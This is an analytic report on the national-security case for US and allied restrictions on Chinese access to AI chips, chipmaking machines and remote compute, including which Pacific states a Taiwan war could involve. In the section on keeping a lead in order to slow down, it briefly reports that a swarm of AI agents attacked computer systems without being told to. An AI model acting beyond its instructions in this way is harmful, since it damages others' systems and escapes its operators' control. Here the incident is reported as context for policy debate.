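# The national security case for restricting Chinese AI, and what it means for countries a war with China could draw in

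## The controls and the countries a war over Taiwan could involve

Since October 2022 the US government has limited China's access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to the machines that make those chips. It does this through export controls, which are legal rules that ban sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence to do so. The Netherlands and Japan have added controls of their own. The main official reason is security, because advanced AI could strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. American planners mainly prepare for a war over Taiwan, a self-governing island of some 23 million people. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the same few countries are involved in both the chip supply chain and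 a possible war.

### Why AI takes so many chips

An AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training means repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the model's outputs improve, and nearly all of the work is simple multiplication and addition. An ordinary processor does a handful of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, does thousands, which is why a chip designed for video games became the basis of the AI industry. The Pentagon found in 2017 that its existing computers could not handle the work for Project Maven, its first large AI programme, according to Gregory Allen's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven had to build its own infrastructure, and its budget eventually passed $250 million a year.

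In this report, an advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor powerful enough to fall under US export limits, such as Nvidia's H200 or its newer Blackwell series. By 2025, the largest developers had reached training runs of 10²⁶ operations. An H200 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that, so a single chip would need nearly 8,000 years to complete a run of that size. Fifty thousand of them, connected so that they can constantly exchange results, would finish in about two months.

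Producing one answer with a finished model takes far less processing power, usually called compute, than training the model. But running models can still take a lot of compute in total, because a popular service produces answers for millions of people at once and an AI agent may work on one task for hours. A country with few chips can therefore end up training weaker models and running fewer copies of the models it has.

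### Who makes the chips and the machines

No country makes an advanced AI chip by itself. Nvidia and its rival AMD design their chips in the United States but own no chip factories. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep up with it. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest.

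The Netherlands, Japan and the United States account for nearly 90 per cent of global sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS. A chip plant needs nearly a dozen types of highly complex machine, by Allen's count, to deposit material, print patterns, etch them and check the result. The best known are lithography machines, which print circuits with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and China cannot buy it. ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon make the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, some of which China can still buy. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States lead in many of the other types.

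David Feith, who handled technology policy on the White House's National Security Council, argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that finished chips give China compute now, while chipmaking machines would let it make its own chips later. He thinks the controls on these machines may be the most important part of the whole system of controls. They are also the part where the United States depends most on other governments.

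### The US controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. It applied to all of China, not just military buyers, because, according to Allen, Chinese resellers had reliably passed chips to the PLA despite the older ban on sales to the military.

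Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the technical limits to cover them. From 17 November, exporters also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A further rule in December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment. It also widened the foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to claim control over goods that foreign firms make with American technology. Without the foreign direct product rule, the United States would have little control over chips exported from Taiwan.

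The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled the export of some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule, so it never took practical effect. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status.

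Dropping the Diffusion Rule put in doubt the restriction on Chinese subsidiaries abroad, which the Biden administration had folded into it. Feith told the Senate that, with the rule's status unclear, these subsidiaries could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips in Malaysia or Singapore. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the 2023 license requirement still applied.

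The administration meanwhile loosened its policy on direct sales to China. It blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200. A rule of 13 January 2026 put this into practice but left Blackwell chips off limits. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would judge each licence application for such sales separately instead of presuming that it should refuse. BIS's *News and Updates* lists the conditions: the sale must not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product.

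The opening produced less trade than either its supporters or its critics expected. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, restricted imports. In November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese government approval, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped but did not say why.

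### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule deals mainly with remote access, which means renting compute over the internet from chips that stay in another country. Export controls traditionally apply when an object crosses a border. A Chinese company that rents time on a data centre in Malaysia moves no object at all, and US officials had known about this gap for years. BIS released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. (Its text refers to "super intelligence" throughout, because a recent executive order substitutes that term for "artificial intelligence".)

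Anyone supplying advanced AI chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, under 2 per cent of the cluster in the example above. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) points out that the limit applies across linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work among several sites. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products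 or videos are exempt, on the ground that they "do not pose the same national security threat".

The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Chip manufacturers such as TSMC must already presume that an advanced processor falls under the controls unless they can show otherwise, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show it when the designer comes from a restricted country. Feith had warned in June that Chinese firms might be ordering advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung through a gap of this kind. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and threatens countries that tolerate evasion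 with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

BIS justifies the rule by citing the use of advanced models to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and cyberattacks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. The rule is interim, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS has listed no chip rule since, but Congress may soon add to the controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 8 December that the House's annual defence bill now contains three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, including the MATCH Act, which presses allies to match US limits.

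### Frontline states and supplier states

A supplier state is a country whose firms make something China needs for advanced AI. A frontline state is one that China would probably attack in a war over Taiwan, that would serve as a base, or that would have a duty to fight. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are both. The Netherlands is a supplier state because it can withhold machines that China badly wants, but it is far from Taiwan, and the mutual-defence clause of NATO, its alliance with the United States, does not cover the western Pacific. The Philippines and Australia are frontline states with little in the chip supply chain to withhold.

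| Country | Frontline | Main contribution to advanced AI chips | US defence treaty | US military presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Yes | Fabrication | None since 1980 | No bases |
| Japan | Yes | Chipmaking equipment | 1960 | Large permanent bases |
| South Korea | Yes | High-bandwidth memory | 1953 | Large permanent bases |
| Philippines | Yes | Little | 1951 | Access to nine Philippine sites |
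| Australia | Yes | Little | 1951 | Rotating forces, shared facilities |
| Netherlands | No | Lithography machines | 1949 (NATO) | Small |

Taiwan would be in the war from the first day, as the target of a blockade, a bombardment or an invasion. It is no longer a treaty ally of the United States, which ended their defence treaty when it recognised the government in Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which replaced the treaty, provides for arms sales and for maintaining the American capacity to resist an attack, but it does not commit the United States to fight. Presidents have mostly chosen not to say whether it would, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

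Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia are all treaty allies of the United States, but none of their treaties covers an attack on Taiwan. The treaties would become relevant if China and the United States fought each other, and their wording differs. Those with the Philippines and Australia cover an armed attack in the Pacific on either party's territory, forces, ships or aircraft, so the sinking of an American destroyer off Taiwan could trigger them. But each country promises only to act in line with its own constitutional processes, and the form of help is left open. Australia's foreign minister said in 2004 that a war over Taiwan would not automatically invoke the treaty. South Korea's treaty covers attacks on territory that either party controls, which would include the American island of Guam but not a ship at sea, and Japan's covers only attacks on territory under Japanese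 administration.

Japan is more likely to be drawn in through its location and the American bases it hosts. Its westernmost inhabited island, Yonaguni, is about 110 kilometres from Taiwan, and the big American air base at Kadena, on Okinawa, is one of the few from which fighters could easily reach Taiwan. The United States has agreed to consult the Japanese government before launching combat operations from Japan. If the government consented, the PLA would have a strong reason to strike the bases, and a strike on them would be an attack on Japan. Since 2015, Japanese law has also allowed the country's forces to fight for a partner when an attack on that partner threatens Japan's own survival. Japan's dispute with China since November 2025 is over whether a Taiwan war would qualify.

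The northernmost Philippine islands are less than 200 kilometres from Taiwan, beside a channel that Chinese warships would use to reach the open Pacific. Several sites open to American forces are in the north of the country, facing that channel. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said in 2025 that the Philippines could not stay out of a war over Taiwan, because Taiwan is so close and many Filipinos live there.

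South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, some of them at bases near the Yellow Sea, across from the Chinese coast. The United States might want to send some of these troops to Taiwan, which would make the bases a target. North Korea might also take the opportunity to attack, and South Korea would then be fighting a separate war. Australia is the most distant of the five, with Darwin more than 4,000 kilometres from Taiwan. It would probably enter the war because its government chose to, or because China struck the northern airfields and the Pine Gap intelligence station that it shares with the United States.

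Much of this depends on whether an American president decides to intervene. If the United States stayed out, the PLA would have far less reason to hit bases in Japan, South Korea or Australia, and the treaties might never be invoked. Japan and the Philippines would still face fighting close to their own islands.

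## The argument for restricting Chinese AI on security grounds alone

The security-only justification for limiting China's access to advanced AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A war with China is a real possibility, and it might draw in the state that is deciding what to do.
2. More advanced AI would make China stronger in that war.
3. Restrictions would leave China with less of this AI, or worse AI, by the time the war came.
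4. The security costs of restricting, such as Chinese retaliation or a higher chance of war, are smaller than the security gain.
5. Therefore a state that is likely to fight has sufficient reason to restrict.

"Sufficient" means that the state needs no other reason to restrict Chinese AI. It doesn't mean that restriction is the best use of the state's money and diplomatic effort, since more missiles or better-protected air bases might improve its security more.

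If premise 1 is false for some country, that country has no reason of this kind to restrict Chinese AI for its own sake. It might still want to help an ally or make Chinese espionage harder in peacetime, but those are different arguments. If premise 2 is false, limits on AI would not help in a war, though limits on the same chips might still be justified for another reason, such as their use in simulating nuclear weapons.

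Premise 3 can fail even if Chinese AI is extremely dangerous. If Chinese companies can smuggle, rent or build all the compute they need, restriction would leave the danger in place, and better cyber defences might be the right response instead. The premise also depends on when a war happens. Chipmaking machines add to China's compute only after a delay, so a ban on machines alone would do little to reduce the danger in a war in 2027, but perhaps a lot in one in 2035.

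Premise 4 is easy to overlook. Even if the first three are true, a government could still be right to leave the trade alone if restricting it would provoke more danger than it removes.

### Two meanings of "independent"

People who call the security case independent of economics and morality could mean that it needs no economic or moral support, or they could make the much stronger claim that no economic or moral objection can defeat it. A surgeon can justify removing a burst appendix on medical grounds alone, but the patient can still refuse, and that refusal settles the matter even if the medical reasoning is sound.

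The five steps above support only the weaker claim. To support the stronger one, an advocate would also have to argue that even the smallest gain in security matters more than the largest loss of any other kind. No government acts as if it believed this. Governments admit tourists, foreign students and container ships, even though each adds a little risk.

A more plausible version gives priority only to threats to a state's survival. The advocate then has to show that the AI in question threatens survival and that the particular restriction would meaningfully reduce that threat. Otherwise the restriction's other harms count too, and they could be large. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic and is one of the best-known supporters of the controls, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right,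 slowing Chinese AI by a year might delay treatment for some of China's 1.4 billion people, which premises 1 to 4 don't take into account.

The security-only argument counts economic losses, including those of shareholders, only if they affect the chance or outcome of a war. If lost sales left American chip firms with less money for research, and the US armed forces ended up with worse technology, that harm to security would belong in premise 4.

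### Relative gains and security externalities

Realist scholars of international relations hold that states must see to their own safety because no world government will do it for them. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the 1970s, argued that insecure states therefore have to ask who will gain more from an exchange, as well as whether both will gain. Ordinary economics finds little to object to in a sale that leaves both sides better off, but if a chip sale makes an American company slightly richer and the PLA much stronger, the United States can end up richer and less safe. This concern about relative gains applies only where one side might use its advantage to coerce or attack the other, so it doesn't apply to American trade with Belgium.

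Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, applied this reasoning to chips three weeks before the first controls. In a speech on 16 September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips. The old approach let American companies sell a chip once a sufficiently better one existed, which Sullivan's approach no longer treats as a reason to release it. (The Trump administration's decision to license H200s while holding back Blackwell chips looks much like a return to the old approach.) Even then, Sullivan's argument went beyond security, since he described computing as a source of economic growth as well as a driver of military modernisation.

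Relative gains don't explain why a government has to step in rather than leave companies to judge for themselves. The political scientist Joanne Gowa explains why in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994, reissued 2020). She argues that trade lets a country use its workers and capital more efficiently, which frees some of them for its government to move into the armed forces. Trade with an adversary therefore adds to the adversary's potential military power, almost regardless of which goods are traded. The buyer and seller have no reason to take this into account, just as a factory and its customers have no reason to consider the harm its smoke does to the neighbours. Economists call such a side effect an externality, and this one is a security externality.

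AI chips could strengthen the PLA in two ways. Indirectly, a Chinese company that can buy H200s saves the money and engineers it would otherwise spend on getting the same work out of worse chips, which could free resources for the military. This is Gowa's general mechanism, and it applies to other traded goods, such as soybeans. More directly, the company, or a customer with military links, could use the chips to train or run a model for the PLA. Advocates of the controls need the direct argument, because the indirect one is a reason to distrust nearly all trade with China, and few of them want to end that trade.

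When the trading partner is an ally, the externality is a benefit. A richer Japan can afford stronger forces, which make the United States safer. Gowa's theory thus predicts that states will trade more freely with allies than with adversaries, and Cold War trade broadly followed the two alliance blocs. Feith recommended the same pattern to the Senate in June 2026, saying the United States should export confidently to allies and trusted partners and deny China chips, cloud access and manufacturing tools.

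The evidence that states generally behave this way is weaker than the Cold War example suggests. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, noted that earlier studies had reached inconsistent results on whether alliances increase trade. *Arming in the Global Economy* (2019), a CESifo working paper, also challenges the idea that trade with an adversary must feed an arms race. It models two countries in conflict over productive resources and finds that trade between them reduces each one's incentive to arm, for any given level of arming by the other. If their resources are similar enough, trade reduces the amount both waste on conflict. Otherwise, one of them may arm more. However, the model concerns trade in general, and a good with direct military uses could have a different effect.

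Gowa's theory doesn't support the view that security reasons can't be outweighed. The standard response to an externality is to weigh it against the gains from the trade, and the answer may be a tax or a quota instead of a ban. A government that counted only security would have to ban every export that helped China's armed forces at all, including soybeans, unless the ban itself would make the country less safe. Only premise 4 keeps a strict security-only argument for limiting chips from also justifying a total embargo.

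### CoCom and the difference between an embargo and economic warfare

Western governments had a similar argument during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris. CoCom kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and "dual-use" industrial goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

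The members of CoCom, the committee through which the US and its allies coordinated Cold War export controls, disagreed about what its lists were for. A strategic embargo withholds goods that would add directly and significantly to an enemy's military strength, while economic warfare aims to weaken the enemy's whole economy, on the theory that a poorer country can afford fewer weapons. American officials leaned towards economic warfare in the early years. West European governments, which had more trade to lose, wanted a shorter list and got one in 1954. The US Congress extended its export law in 1962 to goods that would add to an adversary's economic potential, then dropped that language in 1969.

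The line between civilian and strategic goods was never easy to draw. Nikita Khrushchev joked that buttons were strategic, because a soldier without them would have to hold up his trousers. Computers and machine tools were harder cases, since a factory could use the same machine to make tractors or tanks. In 1976 a Pentagon panel recommended putting more effort into controlling design and manufacturing know-how than finished products, since a country with the know-how could make its own. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security and a former White House official, applied the same reasoning to chipmaking equipment in his 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He argued that a country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but that the machines are exceptionally hard to copy.

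Feith makes a simpler comparison, "We would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union," but it assumes that premise 2 is true. A rocket has few civilian uses, and one that could reach orbit could also carry a warhead. An AI chip is much closer to the computers on CoCom's dual-use list.

The present ban covers all of China, but CoCom's controls also covered whole countries, so the ban's breadth doesn't show that it is economic warfare. A civilian Soviet factory couldn't freely buy a controlled machine tool, since nobody could be sure the machine would stay there. The US controls cover all of China for the same reason. Chhabra adds that under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the state deliberately channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work. The list of banned goods is also fairly short, and ordinary phone, laptop and car chips fall below the limits. By these measures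 the policy resembles a strategic embargo.

A chip ban imposed for security reasons is also likely to hold back China's civilian AI, because a cluster large enough to train a model for the PLA can also train one for drug discovery. In a footnote to his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that the goal was to prevent China from gaining military dominance and that everyone should enjoy AI's benefits in science, medicine and quality of life. But the more AI transforms the rest of the economy, the more a chip ban works like economic warfare, even if nobody intends it to. Some advocates do seem to intend part of this effect. Chhabra wants the largest possible lead in AI and also in the "scientific, technological and manufacturing applications" that AI could transform.

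So the ban is a strategic embargo in the goods it covers and its official purpose, but its effects could approach those of economic warfare. On security grounds alone, that is not an objection in itself, but it makes premise 4 harder to defend, because a government that thinks another country is trying to hold back its whole economy has more reason to retaliate. China's government already talks this way. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's proposals proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

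### How the argument's supporters make it

None of the prominent supporters argues for restrictions on security grounds alone. They mix claims about security with claims about democracy and markets, and they give some of the four premises more attention than others.

Neither Chhabra nor Feith estimates the chance of a war over Taiwan in his written testimony. Chhabra comes closest to the subject when he warns that American deterrence won't be credible if the United States could run out of critical munitions within weeks.

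Amodei's worry in January 2025 was broader than any particular war. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to take millions of chips to make. If China could get those chips, both it and the United States would have such AI. China might then put more of its talent and money into military uses, and its large industrial base could help it take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and they might keep their lead for a long time because AI could help build still better AI (recursive self-improvement).

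If China dominated other countries in this way, it might never need to fight them. Amodei's argument would therefore give even countries far from Taiwan a reason to restrict Chinese AI, without relying on premise 1. But it depends on a much larger claim about what AI can do.

The supporters say far more about the military value of AI. Feith describes an age of "personalized warfare", in which states can find and kill chosen individuals or destroy chosen aircraft. He cites Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of their 2025 war, and a Ukrainian operation that launched drones from deep inside Russia against strategic aircraft on the ground. But Feith doesn't show how much either attack depended on AI, or whether that AI was the kind that needs a large cluster of advanced chips.

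Chhabra's point about industry is more directly relevant to a long war. By his figures, China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. The same AI might therefore add more to China's weapons output than to America's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that treats the military balance separately from repression and global norms, argues that a government could deploy a new AI capability in weeks. Its example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access to it.

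Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, objects to this reasoning in *The Race to What?* (2026). He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks a "lead in AI" is too vague to imply military domination. The lead might be in cyberattack, in robotics or only on a benchmark, and it might disappear with the next release. He wants advocates to name a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other and that survives the other side's countermeasures. Premise 2 does require such a difference. The Mythos example comes close to meeting that requirement as long as defenders lack an equivalent model, but the general claim that whoever leads in AI will lead in war does not.

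On premise 3, Chhabra argues that China has plenty of energy and talent and meaningfully lags only in compute, which makes chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor the United States can control. Amodei went further in 2025 and called well-enforced controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips. By September 2026 he was asking for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and for action against smuggling and remote access. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as writing that such measures would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

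In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the 2025 essay, a commenter raised a different problem, that China could steal the first such models. The commenter also offered the best reply, that China might still lack the compute to run many copies of them.

Premise 4 gets the least attention. Feith answers several objections to the controls, including the charge that they drive China to build its own industry, but he doesn't ask whether they raise the risk of war. He mentions that the Trump administration shelved a rule covering the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after China threatened to retaliate. Feith treats this as an example of weak policy, but it is also evidence that the US government took the threat seriously. Chhabra notes that China licenses exports of rare earths and magnets, which other countries need, and treats this as a trap to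 escape, but doesn't compare the damage China could do with the benefit of tighter controls.

Anthropic's paper does argue that a large lead would itself be safer. If American and Chinese companies were neck and neck, Anthropic reasons, each would feel pressure to release models without proper safety testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore hopes to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. This argument concerns accidents and misuse, though, and doesn't address how China's leaders would react to falling so far behind.

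#### What remains without democracy and markets

Chhabra calls the contest between democratic and authoritarian values "perhaps most important", ahead of national security in the narrow sense. Feith likewise told senators that the contest was about more than economic or military advantage. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

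Someone arguing from security alone can use the nature of China's government as evidence of how it is likely to behave, as Amodei did in 2025 when he pointed out that it had acted aggressively abroad. But they can't count the spread of democratic values as a benefit in its own right. Their argument would apply equally to a democratic China that was just as likely to attack Taiwan, and it wouldn't apply to a dictatorship that threatened nobody.

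The arguments about market share also need to be separated into security reasons and other reasons. Feith worries that chip sales would help Chinese companies build stronger cloud services and export their AI infrastructure. Chhabra fears a repeat of 5G, in which subsidised Chinese suppliers crowded out Western ones. Lost market share matters to security only if it makes a country easier to attack or coerce, for example by leaving its communications dependent on a Chinese supplier. Chhabra gives both kinds of reason for Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, which the company extended in September 2025 to their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. His security reason is that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and work with the PLA. He also says that American AI shouldn't help Chinese platforms win global market share, which isn't a security reason by itself.

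Most of the main proposals still have a security rationale without the democratic and commercial reasons. Limits on advanced chips, chipmaking machines and remote access all affect how much compute the PLA could use. The case for denying China a share of overseas AI markets is much weaker on security grounds alone.

#### The lead as time to slow down

In essays of September and November 2026, Amodei gave another reason to keep the American lead, which was that it would leave room to slow down. In September he called on companies to slow their improvement of AI, because AI was increasingly building its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being told to. As Bauschard summarises the argument, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Amodei warned that those projects would take risks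 that American companies were carefully avoiding, and that even if nothing went wrong they could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with drones. In November he repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

This is also a security argument, but the danger is partly accidental, so the argument could justify restrictions even if a war over Taiwan were very unlikely. The risk that restrictions make China less willing to cooperate also matters more here, because the plan eventually needs China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by the state-run Global Times, called it contradictory to ask for cooperation while trying to slow China down. Rivals have negotiated arms limits while denying each other technology, so the two aren't strictly contradictory, but it is uncertain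 whether China would agree on those terms.

Other experts in the same article attributed Amodei's position to commercial interest. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open models. That interest is real and a good reason to check Anthropic's factual claims against other evidence. But it can't explain the whole position, because Sullivan called for the largest possible lead while in government, two months before ChatGPT appeared.

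### A worked example with invented numbers

Supporters of restrictions rarely compare the harms and benefits, so this example uses invented numbers to show how the comparison would work. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a war over Taiwan, and such a war has a 70 per cent chance of drawing in a certain country. Fighting would do that country 100 units of harm, a measure that combines deaths, destruction and all other harm. Restrictions on Chinese AI would cut the harm by 5 per cent, to 95 units.

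The country's expected loss is 0.10 × 0.70 × 100 = 7 without restrictions and 0.10 × 0.70 × 95 = 6.65 with them, a gain of 0.35. A second country faces the same war but has only a 10 per cent chance of joining it.

| | Likely to fight | Unlikely to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the war draws it in | 70% | 10% |
| Expected loss without restrictions | 7 | 1 |
| Expected loss with restrictions | 6.65 | 0.95 |
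| Gain from restrictions | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Chance of war that cancels the gain | about 10.5% | about 10.5% |
| Cost of retaliation that cancels the gain | 0.35 | 0.05 |

If the restrictions also make war more likely, the gain shrinks quickly. For the first country it disappears when the chance of war reaches 7 ÷ (0.70 × 95), or about 10.5 per cent, an increase too small for any intelligence agency to detect reliably.

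The break-even point is the same for both countries because it depends only on how much the restrictions reduce the harm a war would do. If they reduce it by a fraction *r*, the benefit is cancelled out once the chance of war has grown by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). For a 20 per cent reduction, that happens when the chance of war rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. The premise about AI's military value is therefore linked to the premise about the restrictions' downsides, because a state can risk more provocation by withholding AI that would matter more in the war.

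Worse AI could instead make China's leaders less confident of winning. If that cut the chance of war to 9.5 per cent, the first country's expected loss would fall to about 6.32 and its gain would nearly double, to 0.68.

Retaliation matters more to the second country because it has less to gain from restricting Chinese AI. China could cut off supplies of rare earths next month, harming both countries whether or not a war ever came. The restrictions benefit a country only if there is a war and the country is in it, which has a 7 per cent chance for the first country and a 1 per cent chance for the second. If retaliation did 0.05 of harm, one two-thousandth of the harm of fighting, the first country would still gain 0.30 and the second would gain nothing. Even without retaliation, the second country's gain would disappear if restricting made it more of a target and raised its chance of being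 drawn into a war, should one break out, from 10 to 10.5 per cent.

The second country might still restrict Chinese AI to protect the first country or to win its goodwill, but neither reason appears in the second country's column of the table. If the second country also makes a machine that China can't get anywhere else, it has the most power to restrict but the least reason of its own to do so.

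## Security arguments for selling to China or controlling less

Some opponents of the controls also argue from security. They accept that a war with China is possible, but they doubt that broad restrictions would leave China with much less AI if one came, or that they would improve security on balance. One group wants to sell China chips somewhat less advanced than the best, so that it keeps depending on American technology. The other would restrict only military buyers, military items and perhaps the newest technology.

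### The case for keeping China dependent

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of selling chips to China. He has often pointed out that about half the world's AI developers are in China, and Fortune (2025) reported him calling it "a mistake to not have those researchers build AI on American technology". Nvidia's strength lies partly in CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that "these ecosystems are hard to replace", and a developer who switches from Nvidia's chips to those of Huawei, its main Chinese rival, has to rewrite and retune a lot of code.

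Huang also worries about which chips other countries will buy. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so anyone can download and run them. If those models run best on Nvidia chips, a buyer in Africa or the Middle East has a reason to choose American hardware. Huang told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. The newsletter Big Technology called this point about models spreading abroad the strongest part of the interview.

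In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Huang cited 5G as a precedent. He said Huawei had a billion Chinese phone users to itself, grew large by serving them and then sold its networks abroad. He expected China to do the same with AI if American companies stayed out.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, shared much of this view. Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society, reports that Sacks objected to seeking an absolute lead over China, because it gave Chinese industry a massive incentive to replace American hardware and software. Sacks and Huang wanted to sell less advanced chips to keep Chinese developers "addicted" to parts of the American system. (Triolo advises companies on China and technology policy.)

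Most of these arguments concern market position, but another is that China's dependence on American technology would let the United States threaten to cut it off in a crisis. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, describes the opponents of tight controls as betting that this dependence will turn into "strategic leverage". Huang was more cautious. When Patel asked him how building on American technology would stop China from launching AI-assisted cyberattacks, he replied, "There's no guarantee either way."

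### Why Washington allowed the H200

Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales partly followed this reasoning. Triolo says that Huang and Sacks persuaded him partly by pointing out that the chip was already a full generation, or more than 18 months, behind the best. Supporters also expected the sales to pay for American research, show American companies what Chinese developers were doing, and avoid the retaliation a blanket ban could provoke.

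Trump had other motives too. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and raised money. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, which allows the US government to charge a 25 per cent tariff. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, quote Trump as saying that "the United States is getting 25% of the chips" by value. They add that shipments to China may not exceed half of domestic American sales. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, warned Congress that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", including its nuclear weapons design and autonomous drones.

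### What the lever would need in a war

A chip that China has already bought keeps working after sales stop. If a Chinese company bought 100,000 H200s a year for three years and Washington then cut it off, the company would still have about 300,000 chips when the fighting began. It would lose the fourth year's delivery and, more gradually, spare parts and software updates, but those losses might not noticeably affect the PLA in a war of a few weeks.

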